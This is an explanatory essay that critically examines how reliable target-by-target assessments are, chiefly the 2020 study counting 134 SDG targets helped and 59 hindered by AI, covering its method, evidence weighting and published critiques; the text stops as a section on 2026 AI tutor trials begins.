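# How reliable are target-by-target assessments of a technology's societal impact?

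## What is a target-by-target assessment, and where does it come from?

A target-by-target assessment is a study that takes a list of policy targets and marks each one as helped, hindered or unaffected by a technology. The list is usually the 169 targets of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. The marks are based on published studies and the judgement of the people who read them. The best-known example, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), found that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%).

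Many institutions have since repeated those numbers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, put both on its page for an event in February 2023, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The University of Oxford's course *AI and the Sustainable Development Goals* also teaches both. Other sources tend to leave out the second number. ITU's 2023 review *Guiding AI* gives the 134 without the 59. In September 2023, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken cited experts who thought AI could advance "nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs and their targets", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *United States decries downturn in SDGs performance, advocates AI*.

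The 79% is a share of targets, but Blinken and others have described it as a share of Goals. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page for the general public, gives what is almost certainly the same figure as a share of Goals, and Marwala (2024), in *ICEGOV Keynote*, speaking as rector of the United Nations University, confused the two in the phrase "134 targets across 79% of all SDGs". Seventy-nine percent of 17 Goals would be about thirteen, whereas Vinuesa and colleagues reported helpful effects under all 17. The six examples are only a few of many, but four of them give the benefits figure alone.

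### Goals, targets and indicators

The SDG framework has three levels, which are Goals, targets and indicators. The 17 Goals are broad aims, such as ending poverty (Goal 1) or affordable and clean energy (Goal 7). Each Goal has more specific targets, numbered 1.1, 1.2 and so on. A letter in place of the second number, as in 7.A, marks a target about the means of achieving the Goal, such as investment. Indicators are the statistics that measure progress on a target. For Goal 7, *What's next for the Sustainable Development Goals?* charts indicators 7.1.1, the proportion of people with access to electricity, and 7.2.1, the share of renewables in total energy consumption.

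Some targets are much easier to check than others. Target 1.1, to eradicate extreme poverty for all people by 2030, has a deadline and a clear end state, and statisticians can count how many people have yet to reach it. One person in ten still lives in extreme poverty, according to IANS's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026). If somebody claims that a technology helps with target 1.1, a sceptic can at least ask how many people it has lifted out of extreme poverty.

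Target 16.6, by contrast, has no date or quantity. Its full text is "Develop effective, accountable and transparent institutions at all levels". A tax office that buys software to detect fraud may become more effective but less transparent, and the target includes no rule for weighing one against the other. Target 17.13, on global macroeconomic stability, is equally vague. Some targets also lack data. The United Nations (2026) had trend data for 139 targets. For the other 30, its statisticians could not tell whether the world was making progress or losing ground, let alone whether a technology had contributed.

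### The basic task

For each target on the list, a coder (a person or a program) looks for studies that connect the technology with that target, then labels the technology an enabler of the target, an inhibitor, both or neither. The team then adds up the labels.

The 134 targets marked as helped and the 59 marked as hindered add up to 193, so at least 24 of the 169 targets must carry both labels. For target 1.1, Vinuesa and colleagues note that AI can identify poor areas in satellite images and so prompt international action, but may also raise the qualifications that jobs demand and so widen inequality. The team did not weigh these effects against each other, so target 1.1 counts in both totals. A target has no mark if the team found no evidence of an effect, which, as Vinuesa and colleagues point out, does not show that there is no effect. The totals also weight all targets equally, so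 ending extreme poverty counts the same as macroeconomic stability.

Whether to trust such a count depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating an assessment gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the assessment measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms each time the same person steps on it is reliable, and it is probably also valid as a measure of weight. As a measure of fitness, the reading is just as reliable but not valid, because a rower and someone who never exercises can both weigh 70 kilograms.

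The AI study would be reliable if a second team with the same instructions arrived at roughly the same totals, 134 and 59, and counted the same targets in each. Two teams could reach the same total but disagree about which targets belong in it. The study's validity depends on what the 134 measures. It might reflect AI's effects on the world, or it might mostly reflect which subjects researchers have chosen to write about, which is much easier to observe.

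### From seven grades to two labels

The format grew out of research on how the Goals affect one another and was only later applied to technology. Progress on one target can make another easier or harder to reach, and governments that sign up to all 169 want to know which targets help or hinder each other. *Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda* (Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how early work mostly sorted pairs of goals into "synergies" and "trade-offs". One of the studies it covers drew its links from the wording of the Goals.

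In 2016 Måns Nilsson, research director of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), and two co-authors proposed a finer, seven-point scale for recording how progress in one area affects others. Nilsson said in an interview with SEI that such progress always has effects elsewhere, for better or worse. The grades are as follows.

| Score | Name | Effect of progress on one target on another |
| --- | --- | --- |
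| +3 | Indivisible | The two are inextricably linked |
| +2 | Reinforcing | It directly aids the other |
| +1 | Enabling | It creates conditions that help the other |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant effect |
| −1 | Constraining | It limits the options for the other |
| −2 | Counteracting | It clashes with the other |
| −3 | Cancelling | It makes the other impossible to reach |

"Enabling" is the weakest of the three positive grades here, but in the AI study an "enabler" is anything with a documented positive link of any strength to a target.

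Weitz and colleagues, Nilsson among them, were the first to use the scale to produce a full set of scores, with Sweden as the test case. They picked two targets per Goal, 34 in all, choosing those that mattered most in Sweden and leaving out the targets about means. Then they built a cross-impact matrix, a table with the 34 targets as both rows and columns. Each cell holds a score for how progress on the row target in Sweden would influence progress on the column target. Scoring each target against the 33 others produced 1,122 scores. The four authors split these evenly, about 280 each, and scored from prior knowledge and "a basic reading of the literature". They wrote notes on the cases that were not straightforward, then reviewed all the scores together and changed some.

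For example, better management of water resources (target 6.5) received a negative score for its effect on renewable energy (target 7.2). Sweden relies on hydropower to balance the variable output of wind and solar, and stricter protection of its waters limits how much hydropower can be used this way. Weitz and colleagues could cite well-researched evidence and an ongoing political dispute to support this score. They acknowledged that every score in principle deserved as much discussion, but that a paper had no room for it.

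Only 4% of the links were negative, and none was scored −3. Adding up a row gives a target's net influence on the other 33. Effective institutions (target 16.6), which are hard to measure, scored highest, with 51 out of a possible 99. Exports from developing countries (target 17.11) scored lowest, with −9. Weitz and colleagues attribute this to the SDGs barely mentioning the benefits of trade, such as lower prices and more variety for consumers. As a result, there was no cell in which to score most of what Sweden would gain from those imports. An assessment of a technology likewise can only count effects on the targets it lists.

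The matrix also allowed a calculation that single labels do not. Influence can pass through an intermediate target, so Weitz and colleagues added half the weight of these second-order effects:

total influence of target *i* = *D*ᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (*I*ᵢⱼ × *D*ⱼ)

Here *D*ᵢ is the row sum for target *i*, *I*ᵢⱼ is its score on target *j*, and *D*ⱼ is the row sum for *j*. If target *i* scores +2 on a neighbour whose own row sum is 10, the neighbour contributes ½ × 2 × 10 = 10 points. If the score is −1, the contribution is −5, because holding back a target that helps others also reduces that help. The top three targets kept their places under this formula, but energy efficiency rose from fourteenth to tenth and women's participation fell from fourth to seventh. The rankings depend on the original scores, and Weitz and colleagues acknowledged that "any such assessment is going to be contentious" and that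 other experts might score differently.

The matrix becomes a checklist if the targets stay along the top and a single row for the subject under study, such as a technology, replaces the 34 rows. Francesco Fuso Nerini, who works on energy and climate at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, led a mapping of this kind for energy, published in 2017. A table in his slides, *Synergies and trade-offs between energy and the SDGs* (Fuso Nerini, 2023), lists the targets down the side, starting with 1.1, with one column for a synergy with the energy Goal and another for a trade-off. It uses the two categories that Nilsson's seven-grade scale was meant to improve on. *Connecting the sustainable development goals by their energy inter-linkages* (McCollum et al., 2018) reports a separate large-scale assessment of how the energy targets interact with the rest.

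Fuso Nerini then led a similar review for climate policy, with Sovacool and colleagues. *Connecting climate action with other sustainable development goals* gives its results as totals by Goal, finding that combating climate change can reinforce all 17 and may undermine efforts on 12. The AI study followed in 2020, with Fuso Nerini as last-named author, and cites the energy mapping among the work that informed its method. Other researchers have since assessed robotics against the same Goals. Much of this work therefore involved two institutions in Stockholm, SEI and KTH. This isn't a flaw, but the studies resemble each other partly because they share authors, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the method suits the job.

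The AI count leaves out two things that the Swedish matrix included, the strength of each interaction and the place where it occurs. A +1 and a +3 both become "enabler", and the AI study gives one answer for the whole world. Weitz and colleagues held that it is "almost invariably necessary" to score interactions for a particular context, because resources, institutions and available technology differ so much. They also thought the two-way split of synergies and trade-offs "overly simplified", useful for establishing that links exist but not detailed enough to guide policy, so by their standard the later technology assessments are a step back.

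The amount of work involved is probably a large part of the reason. *Situating Health Within the 2030 Agenda* puts the number of possible interactions among all 169 targets at nearly 30,000, about 25 times what the Swedish team scored, and Weitz and colleagues doubted that covering them all was feasible. Assessing a single technology takes 338 judgments, one on help and one on harm for each target, which ten authors can manage.

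### The appeal to policymakers

A checklist of this kind uses terms that governments have already agreed on. The member states settled the list themselves in 2015, so ministers don't have to accept a researcher's idea of progress, and each ministry can find its own targets on the list. In slides for the UN, Nilsson (2018) promoted the study of interactions to officials with the slogans "Know your friends and foes" and "Get more bang for your buck", and included a matrix for Mongolia. SEI reports that several governments have tried the Swedish approach while drawing up national action plans.

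The technology version is also attractive because its results can be reduced to a single percentage, which fits in a headline more easily than a seven-point matrix with 1,122 cells. *Digital technologies directly benefit 70 percent of SDG targets* (2023), a press release that the UN Development Programme issued with ITU, has its finding in the title.

Slow progress on the Goals also makes a large number attached to a new technology welcome. In his 2023 speech, Blinken said that the world was on track to achieve just 12% of the SDGs before he cited the 80% figure. By 2026, of the 139 targets with trend data, the United Nations rated 36% as on track or making moderate progress and 49% as too slow, while 15% had fallen below their 2015 levels. Marwala, who had quoted the 134 targets in 2024, was more guarded two years later, arguing in UNU's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on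 Its Own* that the open question is whether governments can steer AI's technical solutions towards outcomes that society wants. Official interest in AI has still grown. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports from UN figures that 128 delegations brought up AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from five in 2022.

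## How did one study count 134 targets helped by AI and 59 hindered?

For each of the 169 targets, Vinuesa and colleagues asked whether there was "published evidence of AI acting as an enabler or an inhibitor." They found such evidence of AI enabling 134 targets and inhibiting 59. This means that somebody has published work connecting AI with each of those targets, whether or not AI has yet changed anything for the people or places concerned.

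The answers also depend on what counts as AI. The team included any software with at least one of six capabilities: perception, decision-making, prediction, finding patterns in data, interactive communication and logical reasoning. This definition is broad enough to include weather-forecasting software, but some of the article's examples still don't fit it. For instance, the team cites Bitcoin's electricity consumption to illustrate how AI's energy use could hold back the Goals on clean energy and climate, but Bitcoin has none of the six capabilities.

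### The authors as experts

The team calls its method a "consensus-based expert elicitation process". Expert elicitation means collecting judgements from experts and combining them. Here the experts were the ten authors themselves, who came from engineering and the natural and social sciences.

For each Goal, one or more main contributors searched the literature, and for some Goals additional contributors then added to the analysis. A reviewer who had taken no part in this work checked the links and the reasoning. The team tried to choose reviewers whose expertise complemented that of the main contributors. The contributors and reviewer then discussed the marks until they reached consensus. A post about the study on a Springer Nature website, *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, describes workshops in which the authors evaluated each other's work.

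The preprint of the article, which Vinuesa and colleagues posted in April 2019, includes a table of who did what. Eight of the ten authors assessed Goals, meeting regularly over about six months. The other two, Virginia Dignum and Max Tegmark, reviewed the paper. For eight of the 17 Goals, which contain 64 of the 169 targets, one author did the whole search and one other author reviewed it. Ricardo Vinuesa, of KTH's mechanics department, covered Goal 1, on poverty, and Madeline Balaam, who works on interaction design, reviewed it. They swapped roles for Goal 5, on gender equality. None of the ten gave an affiliation in public health or education, the subjects of Goals 3 and 4.

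So although ten people signed the result, the mark on a typical target reflects the reading of two or three.

### Accepted sources and the one-study rule

The team accepted four kinds of source:

- published work on real-world applications
- published work on laboratory or other controlled tests
- reports from accredited organisations, such as UN or government bodies
- documented applications at the commercial stage

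The study excluded educated conjecture, real-world applications without peer-reviewed research, media reports and public beliefs. It is hard to tell from this list how a "documented" commercial application, which counts, differs from a real-world application without peer-reviewed research, which doesn't. Vinuesa and colleagues also required publications to be of "sufficient quality", but the methods section gives no criteria for quality and doesn't list databases, search terms or dates, so a second team could not repeat the search from it. According to the Springer Nature post, deciding what was "relevant evidence" was one of the most challenging parts of the work.

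One published study linking AI with a target was enough to mark that target. Most marks have more support, since the team gives several references for nearly all targets. But under this rule, evidence can only add marks. If ten trials find that an AI tool does nothing for a target and one finds that it helps, AI is marked as an enabler of that target. The ten trials don't count, because a null result is neither a synergy nor a trade-off. The totals therefore tend to rise with the amount of literature and the time the authors spend reading it.

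### Grades for the evidence

Because their references differed greatly in kind, Vinuesa and colleagues also sorted them into four types, again by discussion among themselves, and gave each type a weight.

| Type | Kind of reference | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sophisticated tools and data on the particular issue, with results that could generalise | 1 |
| B | Data on the particular issue, but with limited scope to generalise | 0.75 |
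| C | Anecdotal, qualitative work | 0.5 |
| D | Purely theoretical or speculative work | 0.25 |

Each target receives two scores, one for help and one for harm, and each score is the largest weight among the references on that side:

help score of target *t* = max of the weights of all references reporting help with *t*

The harm score works the same way. In the team's example, a target has one type B reference in favour of AI and two references against it, one of type A and one of type D. The help score is 0.75. The harm score is 1, the larger of 1 and 0.25, so the type D reference makes no difference. The target adds 0.75 to the weighted total for enablers and 1 to the weighted total for inhibitors.

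The team took the maximum weight to avoid giving an advantage to targets with many references. This reduces the advantage compared with adding up the weights, but doesn't remove it, because a target with more studies is more likely to have a highly weighted one. If each study is equally likely to be of type A, B, C or D, a target with one study will score 0.63 on average and a target with four will score 0.90, although the studies are no better.

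### Results, with and without the weights

The team grouped the Goals under society, the economy and the environment. Society is the largest group, with nine Goals that include poverty, health, education and energy. The environment group has three, on climate, oceans and land. The weighted figures for the groups in this table are the unweighted shares minus the percentage-point reductions that Vinuesa and colleagues report.

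| Group | Targets | Helped | Helped, weighted | Hindered | Hindered, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 77% | 31 (38%) | 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 55% | 20 (33%) | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 85% | 8 (30%) | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 71% | 59 (35%) | 23% |

The article describes the change from 79% to 71% as a reduction in "positively affected targets", but all 134 targets were still counted as helped. The 71% is the sum of the help scores divided by 169, and it measures how much evidence there is.

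Weighting cuts the enablers by about a tenth and the inhibitors by about a third, because the best evidence for harm was weaker than the best evidence for help. Dividing 71 by 79 gives an average help score of 0.90 for the targets marked as helped, between the weights for types A and B. The equivalent score for harm is about 0.66, between B and C. In the environment group, the average harm score is only about 0.4, lower than the weight for an anecdotal study. The team acknowledges that it found no strong evidence of harm for any target in that group.

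Vinuesa and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the quantitative methods of AI research, which they think bias results towards positive effects. This is plausible, since an engineer who builds a program to predict crop yields can test it on existing data and report its accuracy. Someone who suspects that such programs will widen the gap between large and small farms may need years of data from both, and until then can offer only an argument, which counts as type C or D evidence. Using the maximum probably adds to the difference. The team found more evidence of benefits than of harms, and if a typical target has more studies on the positive side, its help score will tend to be higher for that reason alone.

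The economy group is an exception, as its enablers fell by 15 percentage points and its inhibitors by 10. The team thinks this is because public concern has led researchers to study job losses from automation extensively, while the longer-term economic benefits are harder to measure with current methods. This suggests that the low scores for harms elsewhere reflect a lack of research at least as much as a lack of harm.

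Goal 1 shows how thin the evidence can be. Weighting reduced the hindered share of its seven targets by 43 percentage points, or three targets. Weighting can lower one target's count by at most 0.75, so the team must have marked at least four of the seven as hindered without any type A studies.

### Three marks and the studies behind them

For a few targets, the article cites studies on which the mark is based. The authors chose these as illustrations, and there may be others.

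For target 1.1, on ending extreme poverty, the evidence that AI helps is a method for mapping poverty from satellite images. Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, started with a neural network that could already sort ordinary photographs into categories. They trained it further to predict from daytime images how brightly each place is lit at night, a rough sign of wealth. Then they matched the features the network had learned to detect, such as roads and farmland, with household survey data. The resulting models explained 37% to 55% of the variation in average household consumption between localities in four African countries, and 55% to 75% of the variation in household assets in five.

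This is good research, and the problem is real because many African governments rarely conduct such surveys. By the team's criteria it would probably be type A. But Jean and colleagues tested whether the map was accurate, not whether anybody used it to reduce poverty. The method's advantage over night lights alone was also smallest among the very poor. It explained an extra 4 percentage points of the variation in places below the poverty line, compared with 12 in the wider group below three times that line. They also could not test whether the method could detect changes over time. The Springer Nature post nevertheless cites, as an example of AI's benefits, that it can "track and identify areas of growing poverty".

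Target 14.1 concerns marine pollution. The study counted this target as helped by AI, citing *Automatic identification of oil spills on satellite images* (Keramitsoglou, Cartalis and Kiranoudis, 2006). That paper describes a program that examines radar images of the sea and estimates the probability that a dark patch is oil. The program uses fuzzy logic, an older AI technique in which a statement can be partly true. The researchers tried it on 35 images, using the Aegean Sea as their test area, and reported that it responded "very satisfactorily".

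Detecting an oil spill might help a coastguard clean it up or catch the ship responsible, but oil from ships is a small part of what the target covers. According to the UN's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), target 14.1 is to reduce marine pollution of all kinds by 2025, "in particular from land-based activities". Its two-part indicator covers plastic debris and the over-enrichment of coastal waters with nutrients, and even a perfect oil-spill detector used in every sea could leave both unchanged.

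The study behind target 15.3, on combating desertification and restoring degraded land, is even smaller. *Assessing the desertification trend using neural network classification and object-oriented techniques* (Mohamadi, Heidarizadi and Nourollahi, 2016) is a short note on one watershed of about 99 square kilometres in western Iran. It uses two methods to classify the land in satellite images from 1984 and 2013 as farmland, bare land or one of two grades of rangeland. A neural network labels each pixel, while the "object-oriented" method groups neighbouring pixels into patches and then labels the patches.

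The neural network was less accurate than the object-oriented method, at 92% against 96% for the 2013 image. Mohamadi and colleagues rated both as highly accurate, but the methods gave very different results. For 1984, the neural network estimated 2,842 hectares of bare land and the object-oriented method estimated 1,253. Both showed bare land spreading by 2013, which the researchers attribute to overgrazing and drought. Vinuesa and colleagues reason that such information can help planners prevent or reverse desertification. It may, but the note records three decades of land getting worse and includes no case of a planner using the maps.

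None of the three studies measured an improvement in the outcome the target describes. The A to D grades do little to correct for this because they mostly reflect a study's rigor and generality, so a rigorous study of a map can score 1 for a target about poverty.

### Inconsistencies in the method

Vinuesa and colleagues do not accept "educated conjectures" as evidence, yet their type D evidence consists of "purely theoretical or speculative" references. The team may have excluded its own guesses and those in unpublished sources, but allowed speculation that had appeared in an acceptable publication. If so, a single speculative article is enough for a target to count in full towards the 134 or the 59. Only the weighted percentages, which ITU and others do not repeat, reflect how weak the support is.

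The timing of the grades may explain the inconsistency. The preprint has the same list of refused sources but no grades, so the team seems to have graded the references after collecting most of them.

The team concedes in the article that for "the large majority of targets" the evidence does not come from analyses tailored to the issue, but the weighted results suggest otherwise. The help scores add up to about 120, only 14 or so below the unweighted count of 134. References of types A and B are defined as using data on "this particular issue". A target loses half a point if its best reference is type C, and more if it is type D, so fewer than 30 of the 134 can have lacked a type A or B reference. Either the team graded the references generously or its concession is too broad.

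The article also reports no statistic for agreement between the authors. Discussion continued until consensus, so the final table doesn't show how many marks the reviewers disputed. The reviewers also saw the contributors' marks and reasoning before giving their own view, which makes it easier to agree. To measure agreement, at least two authors would have had to mark the same targets separately before any discussion. Mohamadi and colleagues, in their eight-page note on one watershed, do report a kappa coefficient, which measures agreement beyond chance, for their land classes.

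### How the count changed before publication

In the preprint, Vinuesa and colleagues counted 128 targets that AI could help with and 58 that it could hinder. In the article published in *Nature Communications* in January 2020, the totals were 134 and 59. The net change was two more helped targets in the society group, and four more helped and one more hindered in the economy group. The published article doesn't mention the change.

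The difference of seven marks out of 338 is small and somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of reliability because the same people were revising their own table. The direction of the difference is expected, since further reading mostly adds marks under the one-study rule.

Vinuesa and colleagues became less sure of one claim between the preprint and the published article, but their count of hindered environmental targets appears not to have changed. In the preprint, they wrote that they had "found" that better information about ecosystems, obtained with AI, may drive people to over-exploit natural resources, and cited a 2014 paper on ecological modelling. In the published article, they wrote that this "can be conjectured" and that such misuse "has so far not been sufficiently documented". Conjecture is on the list of refused sources, so one might expect at least one environmental target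 to have lost its mark as hindered. The group totals imply eight such targets in both versions, though the team may have had other evidence for all eight or replaced one with another.

### Limitations that the authors acknowledge

Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They describe the analysis as "the perspective of the authors", and accept that they may have missed relevant literature and that evidence for some links may not exist yet. They argue that having several authors assess and review each Goal minimized subjectivity, but this claim is less convincing for the eight Goals that had one contributor and one reviewer. Six of the ten authors later examined AI's effects on the more detailed SDG indicators in Gupta, Langhans and colleagues (2021), *Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability*, which again relied on discussion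 among experts, this time in a panel.

The earlier energy study that informed the AI study was described more modestly. KTH's notice about it, *Mapping Synergies & Trade-offs Between Energy and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2017), calls it a "formative attempt" that was not meant to give definitive answers.

The AI study also warns that the Goals are a political compromise and may not capture how targets affect one another. It says that self-interest is likely to favour the publication of positive results, and that harms may take longer studies to discover. A "significant fraction" of the studies showing benefits took place in laboratories, or used prototypes or limited datasets, and the paper says that extrapolating from these to real-world effects is often difficult. The count still involves this extrapolation, because it marks a target the same way whether the evidence is a laboratory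 result or a working national programme.

The team also acknowledges a geographic weakness. Their search found "only a handful" of examples of AI applied to SDG issues in countries without strong AI research, and many of the farming systems they found were in wealthy nations. A robot that harvests crops on a large farm in a rich country may be evidence about AI and agriculture, but it is little evidence of how AI affects target 2.3, to double the incomes of small-scale food producers.

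## What does it mean to say that a technology enables a target?

The word "enables" can stand for at least four claims, and they need very different evidence. Take an AI tutor and target 4.1, which is that all girls and boys complete free, equitable and good-quality primary and secondary schooling. Somebody who calls the tutor an enabler of this target might mean any of the following:

- A use exists: somebody has built a program that can tutor.
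- It worked in a trial: pupils who had the tutor learned more than similar pupils who didn't.
- It works at scale: pupils in ordinary schools, with ordinary teachers and budgets, keep learning more because of it.
- It makes the world likelier to meet the target.

A published study of a prototype normally supports only the claim that a use exists. It shows that the program does its own job, as in the three satellite studies of poverty, oil spills and desertification. Researchers can also claim that the prototype worked in a trial if they give it to some people and not to others, then measure the outcome that the target describes. That claim covers only that prototype and those people. A prototype study cannot support a claim about scale, because nobody has used the prototype at scale yet.

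Vinuesa and colleagues move between these meanings. In the caption to their main figure, they refer to "documented evidence of the potential" of AI, which is close to saying that uses exist. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that AI "can enable the accomplishment of 134 targets".

The claim about meeting the target requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology. Taken literally, it is also an odd test. A technology that lifted 50 million people out of extreme poverty by 2030 would be a triumph, but hundreds of millions would remain, so the chance of meeting target 1.1 would still be close to zero. A more useful measure is the difference in the target's indicator:

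contribution of a technology = expected indicator in 2030 with it − expected indicator in 2030 without it

No cell in the 2020 table contains an estimate of this kind.

### Information and action

Even a tool that works well may only inform people. Falk and van Wynsberghe (2023), in *Challenging AI for Sustainability*, separate AI systems that only predict or monitor, such as software that forecasts wind speed, from systems that also act, such as software that manages the flow of power in a small grid. They would reserve the label "AI for Sustainability" for systems with some action attached, because they see inaction as the main obstacle to dealing with climate change.

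One of their examples is a paper about predicting coastal floods. The paper did not present its work as AI for sustainability, but the publisher Elsevier's keyword searches, with some help from machine learning, matched it to four Goals, including climate action and life below water.

Their rule seems too strict in one respect. A flood forecast can save many lives in a town that has an evacuation plan, even though the software doesn't evacuate anyone itself. But this claim needs evidence that the town has such a plan and uses the forecast, and the three satellite studies lack that evidence.

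### What a count leaves out

A hypothetical government lets software decide who receives welfare payments. The table gives invented effects on six targets, with the value the public gains or loses each year.

| Target | Effect of the software | Value a year | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.3, energy efficiency | The welfare office closes a floor and uses less electricity | +$0.1 million | Helped |
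| 8.2, productivity | Staff handle claims slightly faster | +$0.5 million | Helped |
| 11.6, cleaner cities | Fewer people drive to the office | +$0.1 million | Helped |
| 12.5, less waste | The office prints fewer letters | +$0.1 million | Helped |
| 16.10, public access to information | The payment rules go online | +$0.2 million | Helped |
| 1.3, social protection | The software wrongly stops payments of $3,000 each to 20,000 poor families | −$60 million | Hindered |

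By count, the technology helps five targets and hinders one, or 83% against 17%. In money, the public gains $1 million and loses $60 million. Grading the evidence from A to D would not fix this mismatch, because the office could have perfect records of a small benefit, such as printing fewer letters.

The count also doesn't adjust for what would have happened without the technology. If the government was going to put its payment rules online anyway, the software shouldn't be credited with that, but a coder who finds a study of the new website will still mark target 16.10 as helped.

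Adding up the money would be better, but it would still leave out who gains and who loses. Losing $3,000 may mean eviction for a poor family, while saving the same amount would make little difference to the office. Somebody also has to decide how much each target matters. Because a count weights all targets equally, the weight of a Goal depends on how many targets the negotiators wrote for it. Goal 17, on global partnership, has 19 targets and Goal 13, on climate, has five, so partnership counts for nearly four times as much as climate.

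### Sætra's critique

The Norwegian researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra published a detailed critique of the 2020 study in 2021. His main objection is that the study examines each target separately for isolated effects of AI, although AI is part of a wider economic and political system and the Goals affect one another.

Sætra separates effects at three levels. AI might raise growth in one country (the meso level) while widening gaps between people inside it (the micro level) and between that country and others (the macro level). In one of Sætra's examples, expensive automated equipment may make farms in rich countries more productive and leave farmers in poor countries further behind. Vinuesa and colleagues cite this gap as a way in which AI could hold back some targets of Goal 2, on hunger. But with two yes-or-no labels, they cannot record that the benefit and the harm come from the same machines,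 or which is larger.

The critique also distinguishes direct effects on a Goal from indirect ones, which reach it through another Goal. Sætra sorts the 17 Goals on this basis. Goals 8 and 9, on growth, work, industry and innovation, rank highest because AI could affect them strongly and changes there spread to most of the others. AI could also matter a lot for poverty and hunger, but mainly indirectly. Sætra expects only minor effects on water, energy, oceans, life on land and partnership. Vinuesa and colleagues, by contrast, marked every target on poverty, water and energy as helped by AI.

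Much of this difference comes from how the two treat innovation. Suppose AI speeds up research, and the research leads to better medicines, cheaper clean energy and faster growth. A coder who assesses each target in turn will mark benefits under health, energy and poverty, though all of them follow from faster research. Sætra would credit AI once, under innovation, and regards the other marks as double counting.

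Marking all of these targets as "helped" can be accurate. If AI reduces poverty through growth, for example, it does help target 1.1. But the marks aren't separate reasons for optimism. Suppose ten targets benefit from AI only if it raises growth, and there is a 60% chance that it does. Then there is a 40% chance that AI helps none of them. If the ten benefits were independent, each with a 60% chance, the chance of AI helping none would be about one in 10,000. Weitz and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their Swedish matrix by calculating indirect influence separately and giving it half weight.

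Sætra also points out that one demonstration is often evidence for both labels. Criminals can use a model that detects money laundering to learn how to avoid detection. Software that tracks fish stocks can guide a patrol boat or an illegal fishing fleet. Under the one-study rule, the table includes the benefit once the engineers publish their results, but includes the harm only after somebody writes about it.

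Other parts of the critique are weaker. Sætra reads the evidence-weighted percentages as the share of targets with proof and the unweighted percentages as possible effects, but both are based on published references. Sætra also criticizes the team for disregarding speculative work, although the team did accept speculative references.

More seriously, Sætra replaces the count with one author's theoretical analysis, which is probably harder to repeat. Another scholar could put energy in the top group, and the method would give no way to settle who was right. Sætra argues that nobody can find empirical evidence for every indirect, long-term effect of AI, so a study that admits only such evidence will miss some of the most important effects. That is a good reason to add theory to the evidence, but it doesn't make the theoretical rankings reliable.

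### Counts as a map of the literature

A defender of the counts could accept most of these objections and still find the counts useful. On this view, the 134 and the 59 show where researchers have reported a connection, not how large AI's effects are, and each reported connection is a hypothesis for others to test. The 2020 article gives this view some support. Vinuesa and colleagues say they weighted the evidence partly to "identify research gaps", and they urge researchers and funders to pay more attention to local problems in poorer countries.

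Treating the assessment as a map of publications answers the complaint about effect size, since readers don't expect such a map to show how large an effect is. It also makes the marks that depend on innovation less of a problem, because readers have no reason to treat the total number of marks as a sum of benefits.

But the table isn't a very good map of the research either. The team acknowledges that its search "was not exhaustive", so a target may be unmarked because there was no relevant research or because the search missed it. A target with one relevant paper also looks the same as a target with 500.

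The map also became outdated quickly, because research on AI and sustainability has grown so fast. Falk and van Wynsberghe found about 6,700 publications on the subject in two large databases, after removing duplicates and some formats. The yearly number reached 200 in 2017 and almost 2,000 in 2022. They planned to sort the papers by type but gave up because the field had no common understanding of what counted as AI for sustainability. As the literature grows, the one-study rule will eventually mark nearly every target as both helped and hindered, and the map will show no gaps.

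The marks are too vague to test as hypotheses. "AI helps with target 6.4", which is about using water efficiently, does not specify a tool, a place or an amount, so no result could count against it. A water company could test a more specific claim, such as "This leak-detection program will cut a city's water losses by a tenth within two years".

The map defence therefore applies best to the references behind each mark, which a researcher can follow up one by one. It is a weaker defence of the totals, which ITU and Blinken quoted.

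### Which effects belong to AI?

Sætra proposes attributing an effect to AI only if AI is a main cause of it. If a mobile banking app would work just as well without AI, its benefits would not count as effects of AI.

Bitcoin's electricity use is one of several illustrations in the 2020 article that would fail this test. Vinuesa and colleagues also cite an energy forecast for all information and communication technology, of which AI was a part. On inequality, they cite the pay of American workers since the mid-1970s, which rose by about 25% for people with graduate degrees and fell by 30% for high-school dropouts. Computers may well have contributed to this, but AI was a minor part of computing for most of that period.

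The benefits have the same problem. The article credits AI with enabling low-carbon cities that have self-driving electric vehicles and smart appliances, but electric cars have no exhaust fumes whether or not software drives them. Loose attribution inflates both totals, and it is hard to tell which it inflates more. Falk and van Wynsberghe argue that the article's broad definition of AI helped produce such a positive result. A broader definition can only raise a count, but this applies to the 59 targets that AI is said to inhibit as much as to the 134 it is said to enable.

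The definition includes chatbots and logical reasoning, so it also covers today's language models and agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). But the preprint appeared more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so the team could have read almost nothing about these systems. Anyone who now quotes the 134 as a finding about "AI" is applying it to them anyway.

The table still describes AI research as of 2019, when much of the relevant work was on prediction and image classification. Some of its reasoning still applies, such as the point that small farmers may not be able to afford the best equipment. For other subjects, such as education, the evidence is almost entirely new.

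### The AI tutor trials of 2026

In 2020, Vinuesa's team marked all ten targets of Goal 4, on education, as helped by AI and seven of them as also hindered by it. In 2026, researchers published several randomised trials of tutors built on language models and reported the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread.

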